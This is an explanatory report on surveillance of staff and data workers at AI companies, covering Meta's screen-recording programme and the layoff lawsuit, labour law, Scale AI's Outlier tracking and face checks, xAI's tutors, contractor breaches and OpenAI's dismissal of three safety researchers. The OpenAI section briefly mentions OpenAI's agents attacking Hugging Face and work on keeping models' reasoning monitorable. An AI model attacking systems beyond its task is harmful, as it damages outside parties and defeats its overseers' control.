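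Meta says the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*). A director in its personnel department said in a declaration to the court that business leaders had used "documented, neutral criteria". But a manager can rely on a score when making a decision, so it matters which records those leaders saw.

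On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" but lacked evidence of how Meta chose people because they "were not in the rooms where it happened", Black (2026) reported in *Wave of the Future*. He thought arbitration could make up for most of their losses, such as pay and health insurance. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on work visas, who might have to leave the country, and ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

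In August Meta argued that keeping the plaintiffs employed would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). Orrick then said the plaintiffs were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). Under their employment agreements, arbitrators will hear the claims individually and in private, so the public may never learn what the evidence showed.

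There is no public evidence that the alleged productivity score used MCI data. Meta announced MCI 29 days before it notified people of their layoffs, so it would have had at most about four weeks of recordings. It had also decided on the size of the layoffs by then. However, Meta could already examine activity on company laptops under its standard policies, so the plaintiffs' allegation does not depend on MCI.

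### How a promise about purpose can be enforced

Stored screen recordings can bypass a company's other security measures. Suppose only 40 people can open a document about an unreleased model. If one of them opens it while the software is recording, an image of the document is saved to a new database, and anyone with access to that database can read it. The reports about Meta do not say that research secrets were among the exposed data, but the exposed tables contained full AI prompts, and engineers often paste code into prompts.

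Recorded typing is also very easy to steal because it takes up little space. Someone who types 40 words a minute for four hours a day produces about 58 kilobytes of text, at six characters a word, or roughly 14 megabytes over 250 working days. Sending that much at 1 megabit per second takes about two minutes, compared with 93 days for a terabyte of model weights. An egress limit designed to protect weights would therefore do almost nothing to protect a year of someone's passwords and private messages.

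A foreign intelligence service could use the recordings to choose which employees to approach. Messages about debts, illnesses or visa problems would show who might be vulnerable to pressure. On 22 June, any Meta employee's account would have been enough to get the recordings, so the service would not have needed a spy on the security team.

A company can make it harder to break its promise about how recordings will be used. First, software on the laptop can remove passwords and personal messages before any data leaves it. Suitable tools exist, and in the week Meta announced MCI, OpenAI released a model that finds and removes personal information. The company can then encrypt the recordings and give only the training system the key, so that managers and personnel staff cannot open them. An engineer who needs to see a recording to fix a fault would need a second person's approval. The company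 can also log each time anyone reads the data, keep that log out of the programme managers' control, and delete the recordings after training.

These measures would slow the engineers down, and a company could still change the rules later. But unlike breaking a promise in a memo, changing the rules would require somebody to alter permissions and leave a record. Access logs could also help settle the argument over the layoffs. If complete logs showed that nobody involved in choosing whom to lay off had read any monitoring data, Meta would have a much stronger defence than a sworn statement.

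Deleting the recordings does not necessarily remove their contents from a model trained on them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Limits on access to the recordings cannot protect what the model has memorised, so a company has to remove private material before training.

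### The right to act together

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that "federally, there is no limit on worker surveillance" in the United States. This is a little too strong, because the wiretap law described in the previous section sets some limits and labour law protects workers who act together.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer had broken this law by firing seven non-union workers who walked out of a freezing machine shop. The flyers at Meta cited the Act. It fairly clearly protects a petition against recording everyone's screen, because the recording is a working condition. The Act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, so some of Meta's managers would have signed without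 its protection.

An employer also breaks the law if it spies on workers' organising or gives them the impression that it is doing so. This is illegal even if nobody is punished, because surveillance alone can frighten people out of taking part. In a 1993 case against the retailer Woolworth, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that a company may not film peaceful protests merely because something might happen. But a manager doesn't break the law just by noticing colleagues handing out flyers in the lobby.

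MCI is harder to judge under these rules. Meta launched it before the petition and gave a reason unrelated to organising, so the recording was probably lawful even when it captured people discussing the petition. Searching the recordings for the organisers' names would probably have been illegal. There is no public evidence that Meta did this, but the organisers had no way to check, and some may have moved their conversations to personal phones.

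In October 2022 the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a rule that would have dealt with this problem. The board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring as a whole would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. The employer could respond that its business needs outweighed the harm, but even then it would normally have to tell staff what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information. Under this rule, Meta would have had to justify recording more than 200 apps and sites to train a model to use menus.

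William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew Abruzzo's memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted her proposal, so the withdrawal left its older decisions against spying on organisers in place. The change still matters because workers cannot bring these cases to court themselves. They must file a charge within six months, and the general counsel decides whether to prosecute it. The board also had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, after Trump dismissed a member in January.

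Losing costs an employer little money, because the board can order it to rehire people and give them back pay but can't fine it.

### What a union or works council can demand

Meta could make MCI compulsory in the United States without negotiating, since its office staff there do not appear to have a recognised union. If they had one, Meta would have had to bargain with it first. In 1997 the labour board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain with its workers' union before installing hidden cameras, because cameras that can lead to dismissals are a working condition. Bargaining need not ruin a security programme, because the two sides can agree how a company will use its cameras without publishing where each one is.

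In much of Europe, staff can also elect a works council, which represents them to the company and is separate from a union. Its powers vary by country.

| Country | Who represents staff | What they can demand | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A union chosen by a majority | Information and good-faith bargaining over monitoring | The company can impose its final offer after a deadlock; the union can strike |
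| Germany | An elected works council | Agreement before the company uses the system | A conciliation board makes a binding decision |
| France | An elected staff committee | Consultation beforehand, with an expert paid mainly by the company | The company can go ahead once consultation is complete |
| Britain | A recognised union | Compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays | The company can refuse to bargain over monitoring |

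A German works council would be in the strongest position. An employer needs its consent for any technical system designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts extend this to any system capable of doing so. Meta would therefore have needed consent despite its promise not to assess anyone, because software that logs typing could be used to assess employees. German courts also allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a company could not use secretly logged keystrokes to justify dismissing a web developer, because it had no specific reason to suspect him when it began logging.

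French staff can delay a system, though they cannot veto it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had started testing before it finished consulting its staff committee. A similar delay at Meta might have exposed the weak access controls before the company collected any data.

British employees at Meta began organising with United Tech and Allied Workers after the MCI announcement. Even if the union wins recognition, the law will not require Meta to negotiate over monitoring, though Meta could agree to.

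A union at a frontier AI company could reasonably ask for participation in training-data collection to be voluntary and paid, and for a representative who can inspect the access logs. It could also seek a ban on using the data for discipline or layoffs, except in serious security cases. Staff at Meta won the 30-minute pause with only a petition, but they had no right to see the access controls whose failure ended the programme.

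### What monitoring does to people

Research provides little evidence that electronic monitoring makes people work better. Rudolf Siegel and colleagues (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. They measured how monitoring relates to each of these outcomes using a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

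| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between people (0.11² = 0.012). Many of the samples came from surveys, which cannot show whether monitoring causes stress or whether companies with stressful jobs monitor more. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples with 23,461 people in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They also found that staff had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive.

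Monitoring might increase rule-breaking. In an experiment for *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 US employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel's team argues that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own behaviour, and found that fair treatment weakens the effect.

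Monitoring can reduce theft if it targets specific acts. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software designed only to detect waiters' tricks with bills. Because the restaurants adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't have it yet. Identified theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent.

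The evidence on skilled workers is more encouraging for employers. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, by Greer Gosnell and colleagues (2020), reports an experiment with 335 Virgin Atlantic captains. The captains saved fuel when they knew the airline was measuring how they flew, and saved more when it also gave them targets. Their job satisfaction did not fall.

Expecting the same result from AI researchers would be a mistake. An airline knows how much fuel a captain used as soon as the plane lands, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea works, and an hour spent thinking looks like idleness in a keystroke log. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) may be a better guide, even though it concerns a Chinese phone factory. When Bernstein used curtains to hide some production lines from managers, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per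 cent, partly because workers felt free to try improvements. AI researchers also need to try things that might look foolish on a recording.

The restaurant study is a poor guide to protecting model weights. Waiters stole often enough for managers to learn what theft looked like, but an AI company may never have seen an employee steal weights. The small average effect on rule-breaking is also of limited use, because a company's security can depend on what one angry person among thousands does.

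These studies all concern monitoring meant to control or assess staff, whereas Meta said it was only collecting training data. Employees who believed that may have found MCI less stressful than a productivity score, but those who didn't would have had good reason to feel assessed. Meta may be able to find out which reaction was more common. It recorded US staff from April to June but not European staff, so it could compare how stress, resignations and security violations changed in the two groups. The layoffs would complicate the comparison, although they affected staff worldwide.

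## Identity checks and activity tracking of data workers

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to frontier AI companies. The complaints concern Outlier, Scale's platform for data workers, who write prompts and rate chatbots' answers. noyb alleges that Outlier tracks these workers with advertising and analytics tools, makes them scan their faces repeatedly, and ignores their requests for their own data. Scale denies this, and no regulator appears to have ruled on the complaints.

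### The complaints against Scale AI

Scale AI's training platform, Outlier, has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Outlier's customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, which owns 49 per cent of Scale. The five GDPR complaints that noyb filed over the tracking of Outlier workers each concern one person, so the evidence covers only a small part of the workforce. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), noyb went to regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria because Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead.

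A tracker is code that a website loads from another company and that sends that company information about the visitor. One Dutch worker recorded their laptop's network traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Noyb's complaints mention up to 19 trackers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports that an investigation by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works identified 16 monitoring tools. The two counts may cover different pages or dates.

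The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session. Such software saves the page's text and layout, then records each change, cursor position and keypress with its time, so it can replay the session without filming the screen. Website designers normally use it to see where customers get stuck, and they can set it to hide typed text. It is unclear from public accounts whether Outlier did so. If it didn't, the replay would show every prompt the worker wrote for a client.

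That would be a security problem for the client as well as a privacy problem for the worker. noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Attackers can also steal the data from an analytics firm. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

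The DiPLab investigation also concluded that data went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a platform where people rate chatbots may need to connect to the companies that run them.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". Scale said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

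### Screenshots once a minute

Scale acknowledges that workers on some projects switch on a monitoring tool that takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video of their screen. The images can include personal messages and other browser tabs. Scale says it deletes screenshots after seven days and video after 90, with some exceptions, and that the tool doesn't use the webcam or microphone.

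A worker can refuse, but then cannot do paid sessions on those projects. In its notice about the tool, Scale says that its legal basis under European privacy law is its legitimate interests, not consent, so its public emphasis on consent is misleading in this case. Legitimate interests could still be a lawful basis if Scale can show that it needs the images.

Software checks the captures, and in severe cases a single image can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay. Suppose the software wrongly flags one image in 100,000. Someone who works eight hours a day for 250 days produces 120,000 images a year. If the errors are independent, that worker has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false flag a year. A human reviewer should therefore check the image before Scale withholds any pay.

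### How a remote face check works

Outlier uses an outside firm, Persona, to check identities. A remote check of this kind usually has four steps.

1. The worker photographs an identity document. Software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery, such as the wrong typeface or a replaced photograph. If the document has a chip and the worker's phone can read it, the software can also check the issuing government's digital signature.
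2. The worker films their face, often turning their head or moving closer to the camera. The software looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a photograph, a mask or another screen.
3. The software turns the face in the video and the face on the document into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. As with a fingerprint door, the company chooses the score needed to pass.
4. Later, the platform asks for a new picture or video and compares it with the earlier one. This is meant to show that the same person is still using the account.

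Outlier pays workers at local rates, so workers in Europe earn much more than those in poorer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for people who want the higher rates. Because of this fraud, clients may get answers from someone without the language skills or qualifications they paid for, and they can't be sure who has seen their confidential projects.

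A single check at sign-up does little to stop this trade in accounts, because the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. Repeat checks work better, especially if they come without warning and allow only a few minutes to respond, because the owner has to be available each time. But an owner who takes a share of the earnings has good reason to stay available. An impostor can also feed a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of someone's face) directly into the software in place of the camera feed. Asking for head movements alone may not expose a deepfake, because it can copy them.

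A platform might also want to catch people who hold several accounts, which means comparing each new face with every face on file. If it has 900,000 faces on file and one comparison in a million gives a false match, a new worker with no other account has about a 59 per cent chance of matching a stranger. A match should therefore only prompt a closer look.

### What a wrongly rejected worker can do

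An honest worker may fail a face check because of bad light, a cheap camera or an old passport photograph. If a check wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest people and the platform repeats it monthly, a worker has about a 22 per cent chance of at least one rejection in a year. Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some groups than from others. Wrongful rejections, which cost honest workers money, varied less between groups.

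The simplest remedy is another way to prove identity, such as a video call with a trained person. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) offers an alternative only "under certain circumstances", which it does not specify. It also gives legitimate interest as the legal ground for face checks, which is not enough for biometrics under the GDPR. If Scale also relies on explicit consent, as its public statement suggests, it needs to show that workers can refuse without being disadvantaged.

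A rejected worker in Europe can also ask for a copy of their data to find out what went wrong. Companies normally have a month to reply, but noyb says four Outlier workers requested their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received nothing. GDPR rights can be useful beyond a single dispute. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used them to investigate how companies treat the people who review harmful content.

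Stronger rights should come from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the directive adds rules on automated monitoring, human oversight and review. A person, not software, must decide to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights also cover freelancers. The directive also forbids platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of faces, which would rule out the search for duplicate accounts described above. Platforms can still compare a worker with that worker's own document.

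Workers can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to his account in 2021 after the app repeatedly failed to match his face. He sued for discrimination and received a settlement in 2024. Uber denied that the automated check was the reason he lost access.

### What regulators could do to Scale

In November 2024, Italy's privacy regulator fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million and banned it from using facial recognition to verify its riders. The decision is a helpful precedent for noyb, though Foodinho had an Italian office and Scale does not.

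Collecting a fine from a company outside the EU can be hard. noyb says that Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no EU office, has not paid its European fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Scale has more to lose than Clearview, because it needs Europeans to train models in European languages and several of its customers have large offices in Europe. But Scale could also respond by leaving Europe, and better privacy would be of little use to workers who lost their work. In 2024 it abruptly withdrew Remotasks, another of its platforms for data workers, from Kenya and Nigeria.

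### xAI's tracking software

xAI has its own data workers, whom it calls AI tutors, to train its Grok chatbot. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that the company had ordered them to install Hubstaff, a program for tracking remote workers, by 11 July. Hubstaff can record the websites and applications someone uses, measure mouse and keyboard activity, and take screenshots. Tutors without a company laptop had to put it on their own computers.

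xAI told staff that the software would give it clearer insight into their daily work and help it direct resources. It said Hubstaff would run only during working hours and suggested a separate login to protect personal information. Some tutors objected, and one called the plan surveillance disguised as productivity. After Business Insider asked about it, xAI told people who had requested a company laptop that they could wait for it to arrive.

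These reasons concern productivity, not security. A company worried about leaks would do better to give every tutor a managed laptop, because it cannot control what else runs on a home computer. Monitoring software on private devices also creates legal trouble in Europe. Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that Spain's regulator fined a company for making drivers install, on their own phones, work apps that collected more data than the job required.

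### Faces and voices as training material

In April 2025 xAI asked more than 200 employees to film themselves for a project called Skippy. They recorded 15- to 30-minute conversations in pairs to help Grok recognise and imitate facial expressions. According to Business Insider, dozens had concerns and some declined. An engineer on the project assured employees that their faces would not appear in a product.

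The engineer's assurance gives workers little protection, because the form they had to sign allowed much more. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the form gave xAI a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence to their faces and voices. The licence continues after they leave the job, and xAI can pass the rights to other companies. Workers earn nothing more from the licence, however successful the product is, but they can still use or license their own faces elsewhere.

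The newspaper also reported that xAI later described such recordings as a job requirement and used the data to develop its AI companions, including Ani, a sexualised female character. If so, some tutors had to choose between risking their job and contributing to a product they might find degrading. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 data workers. Under the reported terms, the company could keep using recordings of those who had signed.

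The same video can be used for a face check and as a training recording, but the two uses need very different rules. To check an identity, a company needs only enough data for a comparison, which it can then delete. In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona promises to delete facial geometry when the check is complete, but the policy covers checks for which Persona itself decides how to use the data. Scale may keep Outlier workers' face measurements for up to two years after their last contact with the platform. This makes repeat checks easier, but two years seems long for someone who has left.

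Training material is useful because the company keeps it and learns from it. Scale's privacy policy for contributors treats this material differently from verification data. Scale promises not to sell or profit from verification data, but makes no such promise about faces and voices in material that workers submit as part of a task. It may share that material with customers, and a separate contract may govern it, so workers should read the contract for the task as well as the privacy policy.

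Deleting face data quickly does not guarantee fair terms. In its terms for verifying photos used to make AI images, Meta promises to delete the face data within seconds, but it also requires users to waive any claim that the verification violates the biometric laws of Illinois or Texas.

To get fair consent for a recording, a company would name the product, set an end date, pay for the use of the person's likeness, and offer equally paid work to anyone who declines. It would also ask again before using the recording for something new, such as turning a recording made to teach expressions into a companion's voice. Companies also have a security reason to be careful, because footage of someone talking and moving their head is well suited to making a deepfake that could pass a remote face check.

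### Contractors as a route for breaches

Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to train AI models, confirmed a breach in March 2026. Attackers had hidden malicious code in LiteLLM, free software that Mercor and many other companies used to connect programs to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ then published what it said was a sample of Mercor's data, including videos of contractors talking to the company's AI systems. WIRED reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor, since such data can show how a company trains its models.

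In an earlier lapse, Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open, Business Insider found in June 2025. Some of the documents contained contractors' names and private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly. In the incident at Anthropic's data suppliers described in the first section, contractors used a platform flaw to access Mythos Preview.

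Contractors and suppliers are clearly a security risk, but monitoring workers' screens would have done little about most of these incidents. The Mercor attackers got in through software, and Scale exposed its documents through its own sharing settings. Contractors at Anthropic's suppliers misused their access, and better monitoring of the access key might have revealed this sooner. A key that worked only for the assigned task and expired each day would have limited the damage without screen monitoring.

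AI companies can also turn contractors into a risk for other employers. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has asked contractors, through the supplier Handshake AI, to upload real files from past and current jobs, including spreadsheets and code. Contractors who try to remove secrets from these files may miss some, and the employer's data-loss prevention software would flag such a transfer as possible theft.

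### Security risk or bargaining power

The known practices only partly match monitoring to the harm people could do. If companies matched the two fully, they would monitor researchers with access to model weights most closely and data workers fairly little.

| Group | Access to secrets | Known or alleged monitoring | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier freelancers | Individual tasks, instructions and some model answers | Face checks, alleged trackers, screen captures on some projects | Can refuse screen captures but lose paid work on those projects |
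| xAI tutors | Training instructions and model answers | Hubstaff on work or personal computers | Some could wait for a company laptop |
| Meta's US office staff | Internal code, documents and plans | Keystrokes and screens, until June 2026 | At first none; later pauses of 30 minutes |
| Researchers with access to weights | Weights and unreleased methods | Access logs, alerts and approval of requests | Can look for work at a competitor |

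Companies may watch their researchers more than is publicly known, so the gap between the monitoring of researchers and data workers could be smaller than it appears. Data work platforms, unlike these companies, may never have met the remote freelancers they monitor, and they need some way to check the hours they pay for. That can justify an identity check and a record of time worked. It is also reasonable for Scale to monitor some confidential projects more closely than others, but none of this justifies telling an advertising network which page a worker has open.

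Data workers have little power to object. The Europeans whom DiPLab interviewed earned about €1,200 a month on average, some 30 per cent less than their cost of living. They compete for batches of tasks and are not paid for the time they spend waiting. Thomas Le Bonniec, a DiPLab researcher, told Reuters that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleeping, a worker would have just over seven minutes per task. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* quotes Scale as saying that contributors "choose when and how much they work".

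Workers elsewhere often have even fewer alternatives. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) points to high youth unemployment and weak legal safeguards in the countries that do much of this work. Contracts can add to the problem. One platform that Google used made workers give up the right to sue as a group, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), which draws on interviews across several industries, found that workers who can't negotiate tend to share complaints or find technical ways around the monitoring. Evading a tracker may help one worker for a while, but it can also look like fraud.

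Bargaining power seems to explain less about who gets monitored than about who can find out about the monitoring, object to it and still get paid. Meta's programme is the best evidence that it doesn't fully explain who gets monitored, because the programme recorded well-paid engineers too. But those engineers could organise a petition, get a pause button and check the software's logs themselves. Outlier's freelancers work alone and needed outside researchers to find out what data the site was sending.

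A regulator could test the security argument for activity tracking by comparing a freelancer with a salaried employee who can open the same confidential project. If only the freelancer has to let the company capture their screen every minute, the company should have to explain what extra risk the freelancer poses.

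## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three deny giving the company's confidential information to outsiders and believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so people outside the company cannot be confident whether they were leakers, whistleblowers or neither. OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room at about the same time, but no public information connects the two cases.

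### The accusation and the replies

The three allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to the Journal's report, summarised in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Some contact with such organisations was part of the researchers' work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let two such organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak and Balesni worked on that investigation.

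Korbak was METR's technical contact, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He got nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

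Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. He says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that he kept his managers informed, worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

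Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If this is accurate, the company could have prevented the incident with access that expires automatically, like Anthropic's temporary access to model weights.

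OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It said on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

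Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share too much, and OpenAI had good reason to control what information left the company after a serious security incident. A lot depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls them "clear", while Korbak and colleagues write that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time".

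### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether any harm followed. It has also not said who carried out its investigation, or whether other staff had done similar things and kept their jobs. Employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal, partly to protect the person's privacy, but that doesn't explain why Korbak received no written reasons.

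The three deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). It isn't clear how the company got access to the phones. California limits employers' access to employees' private accounts, but employers can ask for personal messages that they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

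Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Security-minded people use them so that a stolen phone exposes less, and the setting doesn't show what the messages contained. An employer could still reasonably forbid them for work, particularly during an investigation, when it may have to preserve records. If OpenAI dismissed someone for breaking such a rule, it should say that the offence was using the setting, not sharing a secret.

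On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and its security, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. No reply appears to be public. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

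### The dismissals and exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI had faced similar accusations after dismissing two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive.

He had also written a memo criticising the company's defences against espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relays his claims that he got an official warning for sharing it and that investigators later asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, so outsiders had only two conflicting accounts, as in 2026.

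A month later Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI dropped the clause, released most former employees from it and promised not to take back anyone's earned shares.

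In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asked companies to give up such agreements and create an anonymous way to reach their boards, regulators and independent experts. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they focus on illegal acts, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

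Ending the exit agreements removed a financial threat against former employees but did not protect current employees from dismissal.

### Tracing a leak with AI

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Staff reportedly gave the tool a published article, and it searched internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information and suggested who could have seen it. The report relied on an unnamed source and did not establish that the tool had caught anyone. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the report, and there is no public evidence that the company used the tool against Korbak, Balesni or Wang.

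Suppose an article contains three secret facts, each from a different document. If 200 people could open the first document, 90 the second and 60 the third, perhaps only 8 could open all three. Investigators would start with those 8.

But the overlap is useful only if the journalist had a single source who had read the documents. Three people could have supplied one fact each, or one person could have heard everything in conversation without reading the documents. Safety staff are also likely to appear in many such overlaps because their job gives them access to several projects.

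### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It protects employees who reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The danger need not be illegal, which partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter.

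SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. They have to rely on an older California law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with similar duties who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

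If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A separate federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection is an exception to the offences for which a jury convicted Linwei Ding. It doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone or excuse breaking into files.

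The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had taken documents only to give them to his lawyer. A federal judge let the employer's claim continue because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether that was true.

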